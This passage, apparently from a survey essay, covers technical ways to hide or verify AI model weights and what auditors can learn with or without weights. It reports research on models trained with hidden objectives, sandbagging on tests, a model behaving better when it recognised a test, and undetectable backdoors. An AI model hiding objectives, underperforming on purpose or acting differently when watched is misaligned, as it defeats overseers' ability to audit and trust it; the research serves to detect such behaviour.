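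The owner proves ownership by entering r, which requires only query access to the suspect copy. A thief can't find r but may be able to block it. Random strings look nothing like ordinary questions, so a filter that rejects them would keep r from reaching the model.

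## Hiding weights by hardware, encryption or scrambling

The impossibility proof assumes that the adversary holds the whole program and can run it without anyone's help. The attack goes through one half of the program gate by gate and runs the other half at every gate. It fails if part of the program is on somebody else's computer or inside a device that the adversary can't open. Owners of AI models have several ways to arrange this, and each requires one party to trust another. Other methods leave the whole program with the adversary and only make it confusing. The theorem doesn't rule out such a method working for a particular model, but these methods have no proof of security and a poor record.

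### Keeping the model on a server

The simplest way to protect weights is to keep them on the owner's servers. Customers send prompts and receive text back, so they have only black-box access. They can still train a copy of the model on its answers or, if they also receive token scores, recover one of its layers, but the owner can limit their queries and close their accounts.

Customers have to trust the provider. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as services. They point out that a customer hands over data and gets only the provider's claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used. Cryptography and protected hardware can replace some of this trust, but among the 50 defences they evaluated, every cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider requires the provider's cooperation.

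The owner pays for the computation behind every answer and has to guard the machines against intruders who could copy the weights. Some customers also won't accept the arrangement. Zhou and colleagues note that in finance, healthcare and government, models commonly run in an environment that the customer controls or audits.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

With fully homomorphic encryption, the customer encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on it without decrypting it, and the customer decrypts the answer. Many systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and adds or multiplies them in parallel. Programmers have to approximate the network's other functions with polynomials or repeated multiplication. Each multiplication uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, and when that runs out, the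 server has to restore it with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

Encrypted inference is getting faster. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, processed a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, in 366 seconds on one H100, a data-centre GPU. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, needed 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

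Writing the answer takes much longer, because the model produces one token at a time and much of the space in each ciphertext can go unused. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds up the timings of the separate parts of the computation for the same model and gets 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token on an A100, an older GPU, depending on the length of the preceding text. A 100-token answer would take more than eight hours.

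Division is one of the slow steps in CKKS because it needs many rounds of multiplication. In one test by Yu and colleagues, computing 1/x took 45 seconds. They instead convert the number to a second encryption scheme that can look up the result in a table, which took 4.8 seconds. These approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 1.6%.

None of this hides the weights from whoever runs the machine. Fan and colleagues' server holds the weights unencrypted, and they state that they don't try to protect them. Yu and colleagues keep the weights secret from the customer by leaving them on the owner's server, and use the encryption to protect the prompt.

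An owner could instead encrypt the weights and send them to the customer. The customer could run the model but would need the owner to decrypt the answers, because the same key also decrypts the weights. The theorem doesn't apply, since the customer can't use the program alone. The owner would have to check each decryption request, since a dishonest customer could send in some of the encrypted weights and claim they were an answer. The computation would also be slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a known weight.

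### Splitting the weights between servers

Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. Suppose one of the weights is 37. The owner picks a random number from 0 to 255, say 201, and gives it to one server. The other server gets 92, because 201 and 92 add up to 293, which leaves 37 after subtracting 256. Each share alone is a random number, so neither server can learn anything about the weight from its own share.

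The servers can add two hidden numbers by adding their shares. Multiplying x by y requires some preparation. Before the computation starts, the servers receive shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. They then reveal x − a and y − b to each other, which is safe because a and b are random and neither server knows them. Since

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b),

each server can work out its own share of the product. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes this as the standard approach, and notes that such protocols can protect both the data and the weights. The random numbers work only once. If the servers used the same a to hide another number x′, subtracting the two revealed values would give x − x′.

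A language model needs a great many of these numbers. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 64 tokens using two servers with one GPU each. The computation took 10.6 seconds, after a preparation step that produced 160 gigabytes of material for that one run. The model itself takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. In 2023, a three-party system called PUMA needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

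The measured times also depend on a fast connection. For BERT-base, a much smaller model, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds, but projected 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower long-distance one. By default, their method treats the weights as public and hides only the prompt, but it also works with weights split between the servers.

The weights stay secret only as long as the two servers don't pool their shares. The security proof also assumes that both servers follow the protocol and that someone trustworthy prepares the random numbers. If the owner runs one server and the customer runs the other, each can be sure that their own server won't collude, but the customer again can't run the model without the owner.

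### Protected processors and tokens

Hardware can let customers run a program on their own without being able to read it. Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky worked out the theory in papers from 1987 to 1996. The computer they describe has a small processor that nobody can open, which contains a secret key, and an ordinary memory that the adversary can watch, which holds the encrypted program. The processor fetches one piece at a time, decrypts it, runs it, and encrypts the result before writing it back.

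Encryption alone isn't enough, because the adversary can see which memory addresses the processor uses. A program that looks up a customer in a sorted list, for example, reveals roughly where the name falls in the alphabet. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's solution, oblivious RAM, keeps moving the data and adds dummy accesses, so that the sequence of addresses reveals nothing except the running time. Their best construction slows a t-step program by a factor that grows as (log t)³, and they proved that the factor must grow at least as fast as log t. Oblivious RAM is less necessary for an ordinary neural network than for most programs, since the network reads nearly all its weights in the same order whatever the input.

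The impossibility proof doesn't apply because the adversary never gets code that another program can run. The encrypted program can't run without the processor, and the adversary can't give a circuit a processor as input.

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed that much simpler devices are enough if the user may run the program only once. Each device, or token, stores two secret strings, outputs whichever one the user asks for, and erases the other. The owner encrypts the program as a circuit in which each wire has one random string that stands for 0 and another that stands for 1, and puts the two strings for each input wire into a token. The user takes the string for each input bit from its token, and can then evaluate the circuit on that input but no other.

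These one-time programs would also limit extraction through queries, because the owner decides how many runs to sell. But each run needs its own encrypted circuit. With current methods, an AND gate takes 32 bytes. A circuit of 10¹³ gates, enough to generate one token from a model with 7 billion weights, would therefore need on the order of 100 terabytes.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

Commercial processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a weaker version of Goldreich and Ostrovsky's design. The processor keeps a protected area that the machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to read. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Nvidia added them to GPUs with the H100 in 2022.

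Suppose a model's owner uses it to hide the weights from a customer. The customer's machine starts the protected area and loads the software that runs the model. The processor then signs a report, called an attestation, of exactly which software is running. The owner checks the report and its signature, then sends the decryption key for the weights directly to the protected area. The customer can run the model as often as they like but never sees the weights.

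The owner has to trust the chip makers, their firmware and the secrecy of the signing keys, but the method is far faster than cryptography. In 2024 a group led by Jianwei Zhu measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries on an H100, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting the data that passes between the main processor and the GPU.

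In the autumn of 2025, three groups of researchers published physical attacks on these systems.

- Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50 to break the protection of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory.
- WireTap extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX server, using equipment that cost under $1,000.
- TEE.fail extracted keys from newer servers with DDR5 memory, including ones that use Intel's TDX. With these keys, the researchers could also defeat the attestation that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on, and run AI workloads without the protection.

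Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable in a guarded data centre, where the main worry is other tenants or a dishonest administrator working remotely. It is much more worrying for an owner who ships weights to a customer, because the customer is the adversary and has physical access to the machine. An attacker who can forge attestations could use an unprotected computer to request the decryption key, and the model's owner would send it.

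An owner can avoid this risk by using the hardware to protect only the prompts. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes Talaria, which splits the work between confidential virtual machines and the provider's hardware. Every computation that uses the weights stays on the provider's hardware, and the outputs are bit-for-bit identical to those of the unprotected model. The design assumes that the provider follows the protocol.

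### The record of white-box cryptography

White-box cryptography is meant to hide a key in software when the adversary has a complete copy of that software. Companies use it in pay television, mobile payments and copy protection, where the customer's device has to decrypt data but the customer shouldn't learn the key. The impossibility theorems don't rule out hiding the key of a standard cipher such as AES in this way.

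Stanley Chow and three colleagues proposed the first designs in the early 2000s. They wrote the cipher as a network of lookup tables with the key built in, then scrambled each table's output with a secret random encoding that the next table undid. A single table reveals nothing about the key, but attackers have all of them. In 2004 Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi recovered the AES design's key by analysing several tables together.

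Later designs were also broken. In 2016 Joppe Bos and three colleagues showed how to break most existing designs automatically, without working out how they were built. They recorded the values the program handled as it ran, and searched for statistical correlations between those values and guesses at parts of the key.

A series of public contests called WhibOx then invited anyone to submit programs with hidden keys. In 2017 attackers broke all 94 AES programs, and the strongest lasted 28 days. In 2019 three of 27 programs outlasted the contest, but attackers broke them after 51 days. The 2021 and 2024 contests used ECDSA, a signature scheme, instead of AES. In 2021 attackers broke all 97 programs within two days. In 2024 they broke all 47, the strongest after almost five days.

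Some newer ciphers are designed only to make the program hard to compress. They use very large lookup tables computed from a short master key, and nobody has published a way to recover that key from the tables. But anyone who copies the tables can encrypt and decrypt without the key. Similarly, a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without understanding them.

### Obfuscated models on phones

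Many phone apps contain a trained model, and a user can unpack the app and look for it. In 2021 Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 1,468 Android apps that used machine learning on the device and found that 41% did nothing to protect the model. The rest protected it, usually by encrypting the file, but the team could still extract the model from 66% of those apps with simple tools, because an app has to decrypt a model before running it.

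ModelObfuscator, which Mingyi Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, is designed to protect a model even while it runs. It gives the layers random names, moves the weights out of the model file into compiled code, hides the network's real structure, and adds extra layers and connections that don't affect the result. It doesn't noticeably slow the model down.

The next year, Zhou and several of the same colleagues published an attack on this kind of tool. They recorded what each operation received and produced while the program ran, and recovered 98.76% of the weights. The attack works because the device eventually has to multiply the right numbers together, however confusing the file is. The group then proposed a stronger tool, DynaMO, which also disguises the values that appear while the model runs, but it too has no security proof.

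### A language model with a scrambled vocabulary

Researchers have also proposed scrambling as a substitute for encryption that needs less computation when a language model runs on somebody else's server. These schemes shuffle the numbers inside the network or disguise the tokens, mainly to hide the user's prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) tested whether one such scheme also prevents people from working out how the model does a task.

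They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 10 billion tokens of educational text. Before training, they renumbered the vocabulary with one fixed, secret permutation, so a word that normally has token number 500 might have number 31,207. They compared the result with the standard GPT-2-small on eight sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had worked out which parts of the standard model solve this task.

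To find the parts responsible, they used activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence and on an altered version that led to the wrong name. Then they copied one internal value at a time from the first run into the second, and measured how far each change moved the model back towards the right name.

The overall route that information took through the model was still visible after scrambling. Information about who was who appeared first at the repeated name ("John") and later moved to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Among the feed-forward layers, only the first had much effect in either model. But the results for the scrambled model were more diffuse. Its last three layers kept changing the information, while those of the standard model mostly passed it on, and the effects of individual attention heads were harder to interpret.

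Florencio and Barton conclude that scrambling hinders detailed reverse engineering but leaves the main circuit in place. The evidence that it hinders reverse engineering is weak. Renumbering the vocabulary only changes which row of the embedding table belongs to which word. All the rows start out random, so training with renumbered tokens amounts to ordinary training with a different random start. The two models also learned from different text. Two ordinary models trained separately might differ just as much, so the secret permutation may not have caused the noisier results.

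The permutation is also a weak secret because it always replaces a given token with the same substitute, so anyone who sees enough text can begin to undo it by counting how often each token appears. Stronger schemes use a new permutation for every run, but Florencio and Barton cite an attack that recovers nearly all prompts from shuffled internal values.

### Proofs about weights that stay secret

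Cryptography can also help someone check a model without seeing its weights. The owner first publishes a commitment, which is a short string computed from the weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the owner can't later match it to different ones. An inspector then picks an input x. The owner runs the model and returns the output y with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights give y on x. The proof reveals nothing except that this claim is true. Cryptographers define this property with a simulator, as they do for VBB.

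Checking a proof takes much less work than running the model, because we can check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose someone claims that the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B is C. Recomputing the product takes a billion multiplications. Instead, we can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems for neural networks use related random checks, in a form that keeps the matrices hidden. For functions other than matrix multiplication, they prove that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

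Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which proves one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on a GPU. Without a proof, the same pass takes about a second or less. The proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes, and the inspector can check it in a few seconds. In 2025 a group led by Wenjie Qu published zkGPT, which proves a pass through GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. ZKTorch, also from 2025, takes roughly 20 minutes for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, but it works with many kinds of model without special preparation.

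An owner can combine such proofs to prove a model's score on a public test. At 15 minutes per question, a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take a little over ten days on one GPU. Owners of small networks can also prove some properties that cover a whole range of inputs, for example that changing an applicant's sex would not change the decision for similar applicants. Proofs about training are much further from practical use. In 2024 a group led by Kasra Abbaszadeh needed almost 15 minutes to prove a single training step, on 16 images, for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

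These proofs address what Zhou and colleagues call service integrity, which is whether customers get answers from the model they are paying for. They found that none of the standards and regulations they examined covers this from the customer's side. Proving every answer would be impractical for a large model. The provider could instead commit to all its answers and then prove only a sample chosen by the customer. This would probably catch a provider that often substitutes a cheaper model.

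For large language models, a proof covers only the inputs that somebody has run. If the committed model misbehaves on one rare input, an inspector who never tries that input will receive valid proofs of good behaviour on every input they do try.

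## Whether reading the weights reveals more than querying the model

An inspector who holds a model's weights can run the model, and so can do everything a customer with query access can do. The inspector can also read the code, which for some functions reveals more than queries can. Any program that computes a function in the unobfuscatable family reveals a secret that no efficient set of queries would. But Barak and colleagues designed the family to have this property, so their result doesn't show how much the code of other programs reveals.

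### Rice's theorem, scaled down

A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on the function the program computes. Outputting 0 on input 0 is a semantic property, but containing fewer than 100 instructions is not. Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis that no algorithm can decide a semantic property of Turing machines from their program text unless every machine has the property or none does.

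Circuits always finish, so anyone with enough time can decide any semantic property of a circuit with n input bits by writing out its 2ⁿ-row table of outputs. A version of Rice's theorem for circuits therefore has to be about efficient algorithms. But replacing "algorithm" with "efficient algorithm" in the theorem gives a false statement, because running a circuit once shows whether it outputs 0 on the all-zero input, a property that some circuits have and others lack.

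Barak and colleagues pointed out that this example doesn't require the code, because a single query also gives the answer. They therefore conjectured that having the code never helps with such questions. According to the conjecture, if an efficient randomised algorithm can decide a semantic property from the text of any circuit, then another efficient algorithm can do so given only the circuit's size and black-box access to it, answering correctly with probability above 2/3 for every circuit. Later authors call this the Black-Box Hypothesis.

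If a general virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator existed, it would prove the hypothesis that any property of a function an analyst can decide by reading its circuit can also be decided by querying it. The analyst would give the same answer for the obfuscated circuit O(C) as for the original circuit C, because both compute the same function, and the VBB simulator would give that answer about as often from queries alone. The impossibility theorem shows that no general VBB obfuscator exists, so this proof fails, but the hypothesis could still be true.

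The unobfuscatable family does refute a stronger version, in which the analyst only has to be right about circuits from some restricted set. Suppose the set contains all circuits equivalent to a member of the family, and the analyst must decide whether the first bit of the secret string γ is 1. Anyone with the code can recover γ, but if one-way functions exist, someone who can only query the circuit has to guess. Complexity theorists call this a promise problem because the analyst may assume that the circuit comes from the set.

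Without the promise, the analyst must also answer correctly for every circuit outside the family. For the property "equivalent to a member whose secret begins with 1", changing a member's output on a single input makes the right answer "no", because the new circuit no longer belongs to the family. The analyst might have to search all 2ⁿ inputs to notice the change.

### What a counterexample would cost

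*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) argues that the hypothesis will be hard to prove or disprove. A proof of it would also show that P ≠ NP. Circuit satisfiability, the problem of finding out whether a circuit ever outputs 1, is NP-complete. With queries alone, solving it for a circuit with n input bits takes about 2ⁿ queries in the worst case. If the hypothesis is true, no efficient algorithm can solve it from the code either.

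To refute it, someone would need a property that is easy to read from code and hard to find by querying. Consider whether a circuit outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs. Changing any one output changes the answer, so someone who can only query the circuit has to check every input. An analyst who could find the answer efficiently from the code could also solve circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1. In 1986 Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed how to add random conditions to a circuit C so that, if C ever outputs 1, there is a fair chance that the new circuit does so on exactly one input. If C never outputs 1, neither does the new circuit. The analyst could therefore add such conditions repeatedly and check each new circuit for an odd count.

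Impagliazzo and colleagues extend this argument to a large class of properties. Suppose an analyst can efficiently decide from code whether a function has some property. Suppose also that some function with a fairly small circuit is very sensitive, meaning that there are exponentially many inputs where changing the output on that input alone would change the analyst's answer. Then circuits of size 2^(o(n)), which grow more slowly than any exponential in n, can solve satisfiability for n-input circuits of up to that size. Most complexity theorists doubt that this is possible.

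They prove a similar result for any property that only functions with small circuits have, and it applies to the attempt to use the unobfuscatable family as a counterexample to the full hypothesis. If an analyst could tell which circuits, among all circuits, are members of the family whose secret begins with 1, then an efficient algorithm could solve circuit satisfiability, given a short piece of advice for each input length. That algorithm could also invert one-way functions, but the family needs one-way functions to keep its secrets from someone who can only query it. So the family probably can't provide the counterexample.

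Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if circuit satisfiability is easy. Hao Huang removed one obstacle to proving this in 2019, when he proved the Sensitivity Conjecture. His result implies that for any property that takes many queries to decide, there is a sensitive function. But that function may not have a small circuit, and the proof by Impagliazzo and colleagues needs one that does.

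In *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, Chapman and Williams (2021) called the hypothesis "still a major open problem", but they proved it for very weak analysts, such as those limited to AC0 circuits, which cannot compute whether a string y contains an odd number of 1s. If a circuit C₁ has some semantic property and a circuit C₂ lacks it, then for each y one can write a circuit that counts the 1s in y and behaves like C₁ if the count is odd and like C₂ if it is even. An analyst who could decide the property from this circuit's text could also tell whether the count is odd. An AC0 analyst therefore can't decide any semantic property that some circuits have and others lack, not even whether a circuit outputs 0 on input 0.

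This result doesn't restrict an inspector with an ordinary computer, because they can at least run the model. The original hypothesis would restrict them, but only if they wanted one method that works on every possible circuit. It would still allow a method that works well on trained networks but fails on circuits nobody would train.

### Surprising behaviour and its explanation

Some researchers expect a program's code to be informative whenever the program does something remarkable. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, turns this expectation into a conjecture. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would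 expect somebody to find an explanation, even if nobody could prove it.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that can each be undone. Each circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits and never sends two different inputs to the same output. The property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have this property if it behaves like a random rearrangement of the strings. Suppose n = 10. About a million of the 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,000 such cases, and the chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones.

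According to the conjecture, there is an efficient verifier V that receives a circuit C and an advice string π, and meets two conditions:

- If C has property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice is meant to point out the structure that gives C its property, but it doesn't have to prove that C has it. If V never accepted a circuit without the property, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists consider false.

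For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n as if at random. The first n bits make no difference to P, so we need only consider the 2ⁿ settings of the other 2n bits that end in n zeros. On average, one of these settings gives an output that also ends in n zeros, and the chance that none does is about 37%. V has to accept all circuits of this kind that have the property, but it may be unable to distinguish them from the rest, so it may accept the rest too. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are rare among random ones.

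The Alignment Research Center chose P so that testing could not replace an explanation. An earlier version used the property that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but a verifier could do without advice by trying random inputs. When n = 100, about 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to a random circuit violate P, but these are only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the inputs to check, so a trillion tests would almost certainly find none.

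The argument for applying the conjecture to AI is that a trained network also has a surprising property: it predicts its training data far better than a random network does. If every surprising property of a circuit has a short explanation in its structure, the network's performance probably has one too. The Alignment Research Center would see a refutation of the conjecture as a reason to doubt that such an explanation exists, and perhaps to change its research direction.

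Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that π exists, and gives an inspector no efficient way to find it. A person might also be unable to understand π, since only V needs to check it. Applying the conjecture to neural networks also relies on an analogy with random circuits. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) tries to remove the need for this analogy by using wide networks with random weights in place of random circuits. With a suitable activation function, such as tanh, these networks' outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so one can calculate how surprising a given pattern would be.

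### Predicting averages from the weights

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets the more practical goal of predicting a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same length of time. The average might be the probability that a model does something catastrophic. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, about 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by only counting alarms would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

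For a simpler example, suppose a single neuron computes max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a standard formula gives the neuron's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Someone who couldn't see the weights and instead averaged the neuron's outputs on random inputs would need about 21,000 samples to estimate this average with a typical error of 1%.

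In a deeper network, the sums no longer follow exact bell curves, and the neurons' outputs are correlated. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this by carrying a description of the outputs from layer to layer. The description starts with each neuron's mean and the correlations between neurons. For a more accurate estimate, they add higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve.

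In a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/n², the number of layers is fixed, and the activation functions are polynomials. They also tested it on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, where it beat sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the estimated event became rarer.

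These networks have random weights and receive random numbers as input. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem, and the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a way to handle realistic inputs, such as the prompts ChatGPT receives, as something its programme needs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, provides some evidence from trained models. It reports that methods using a model's internals estimate the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling does.

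Beating random sampling is also a weaker result than beating every query method. An attacker who extracted a small ReLU network's weights through carefully chosen queries could then run the same calculation as someone who started with the weights.

The Alignment Research Center expects the explanation of a trained network to be as large as the network and possibly just as hard for people to understand. In one version of its plan, an algorithm builds the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. An inspector who receives only the finished weights could not use this method.

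### Audits with and without the weights

Experiments on language models compare what auditors find with different kinds of access. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published an audit of a model they had trained to have a hidden objective. They gave the model documents describing 52 invented errors in reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. One invented error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The team trained the model to exploit the errors and not to reveal this objective.

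Four teams had three days to investigate a model whose objective they didn't know. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

The experiment doesn't establish how much the weights contributed. The successful teams could also search the training documents, which described the invented errors in plain English. Only one team worked without the weights, so its failure may have been bad luck.

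Marks and colleagues then tested methods individually. With sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal values into components that people can often interpret, they found evidence of the objective without using the training data. They also found evidence without using the weights, by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had been trained to keep the secret only on its own side. Ordinary chat services don't let customers do this, so auditors without weights can still benefit from more flexible query access.

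An automated auditor did much worse than the teams, even with tools for looking inside the model. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that the auditor, an AI agent, found the objective in 13% of its investigations. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

In October 2025, a group led by Bartosz Cywiński published a comparison of methods for extracting information that a model had but denied having, such as a secret word or the user's gender. In two of the three settings, the best method was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue, which requires no access to the weights. In the third, methods that examined the model's internal values worked best.

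AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published in early 2026, is a larger test. It contains 56 models, made by implanting 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in four ways. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that examined the model's internals helped, but the agent did best with tools that only queried the model, particularly ones that used a second model to write many varied prompts. Several tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but didn't improve the agent's results, because the agent failed to use them well or to draw the right conclusions.

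In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a study of whether auditors can detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Querying the models was unreliable because it failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods based on the models' internal values looked more promising but were also unreliable.

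Changing the weights worked best. After training on a single correct example of the task, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. But this training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer can let an auditor train a model without handing over the weights by running the training on its own servers.

Access to a model's internals also allows experiments that no query can replace. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers found internal signals associated with recognising that a situation was a test. When they suppressed some of these signals, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests. Its good behaviour in those tests had therefore depended partly on recognising them as tests, and an auditor would have struggled to establish this from the model's answers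 alone.

Queries succeeded in these comparisons partly because of the behaviours the researchers chose. A model that flatters its users does so in many ordinary conversations, so someone who tries enough varied prompts will probably notice the flattery. Access to the weights should matter more for behaviour that almost no prompt brings out, but the comparisons provide little evidence about that case.

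### What access auditors have

Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it. For other models, auditors depend on the developer's consent or on the law.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance with the Act when the provider's documents don't settle it. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, although the wording seems broad enough to include them. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

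The Act does mention parameters in its rules for high-risk systems, some of which need a certificate from an outside assessor, called a notified body. An annex entitles the assessor to examine the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Trying other means first makes sense for faults that testing can find. But a model that misbehaves only on a very rare input will pass the tests, and the assessor may then struggle to justify asking for the weights.

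No US federal law gives inspectors a right to a model's weights. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't give inspectors access to models. Government testers in the US and the UK have worked mainly under voluntary agreements with developers.

Private evaluators negotiate their own terms of access. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. METR could query the model and read its reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides from users, but did not have the weights. OpenAI also answered questions about the model's training.

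## Whether a behaviour can be hidden from someone who has the weights

An auditor who has a model's weights may still miss a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in them. A model with a backdoor works normally on almost every input but does something else on a rare input, called the trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model does well on random returns, but its maker knows small changes that will get a fraudulent return approved, and sells them to tax evaders.

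Two theorems imply that no efficient algorithm can always detect a backdoor by examining the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for one simple training method, a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored model that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from an honestly trained one, even given the weights and the training data. Their proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. Kalavasis and colleagues proved a similar result for deep networks that their owner obfuscates before release, assuming that iO and one-way functions exist.

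The defender has another chance when the model is in use. The trigger has to arrive as an input before it can do harm, and the defender can examine that input together with the model.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as a game. The game concerns a class of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

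1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. The trigger x\* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f\* from the class. It must differ from f on x\*, but a random input may have a probability of at most ε of getting different answers from the two functions.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender has to work out which.

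The defender gets the function's full description and can draw more random inputs. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defence wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

The attacker isn't allowed to choose the trigger, because that would make the game hopeless for the defender. The attacker could take any two functions that differ on a single input, call either one the original, and use that input as the trigger. The defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

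The order of the first two steps matters for a similar reason. Suppose the class consists of password checks and the attacker sees x\* before choosing f. The attacker could choose an f that accepts only x\* and an f\* that accepts only some other random string. Whether the defender received f or f\*, the input would be unrelated to the accepted password, so the defender could only guess.

### What unlimited computing time allows

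Without a limit on the defender's running time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For password checks it is 1, because a check can accept or reject any single string but no check accepts two. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters.

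Christiano and colleagues proved that for a class with VC dimension d, the defender's best possible confidence is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger. Here Θ means that the chance of losing is between two constant multiples of dε. So the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

The defender wins by labelling random inputs with the function they received and using these examples to predict its output on the suspicious input. They repeat this with new samples and take a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's actual output, they flag the input. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f\* differ, so that the predictions reflect f's behaviour even if the defender holds f\*.

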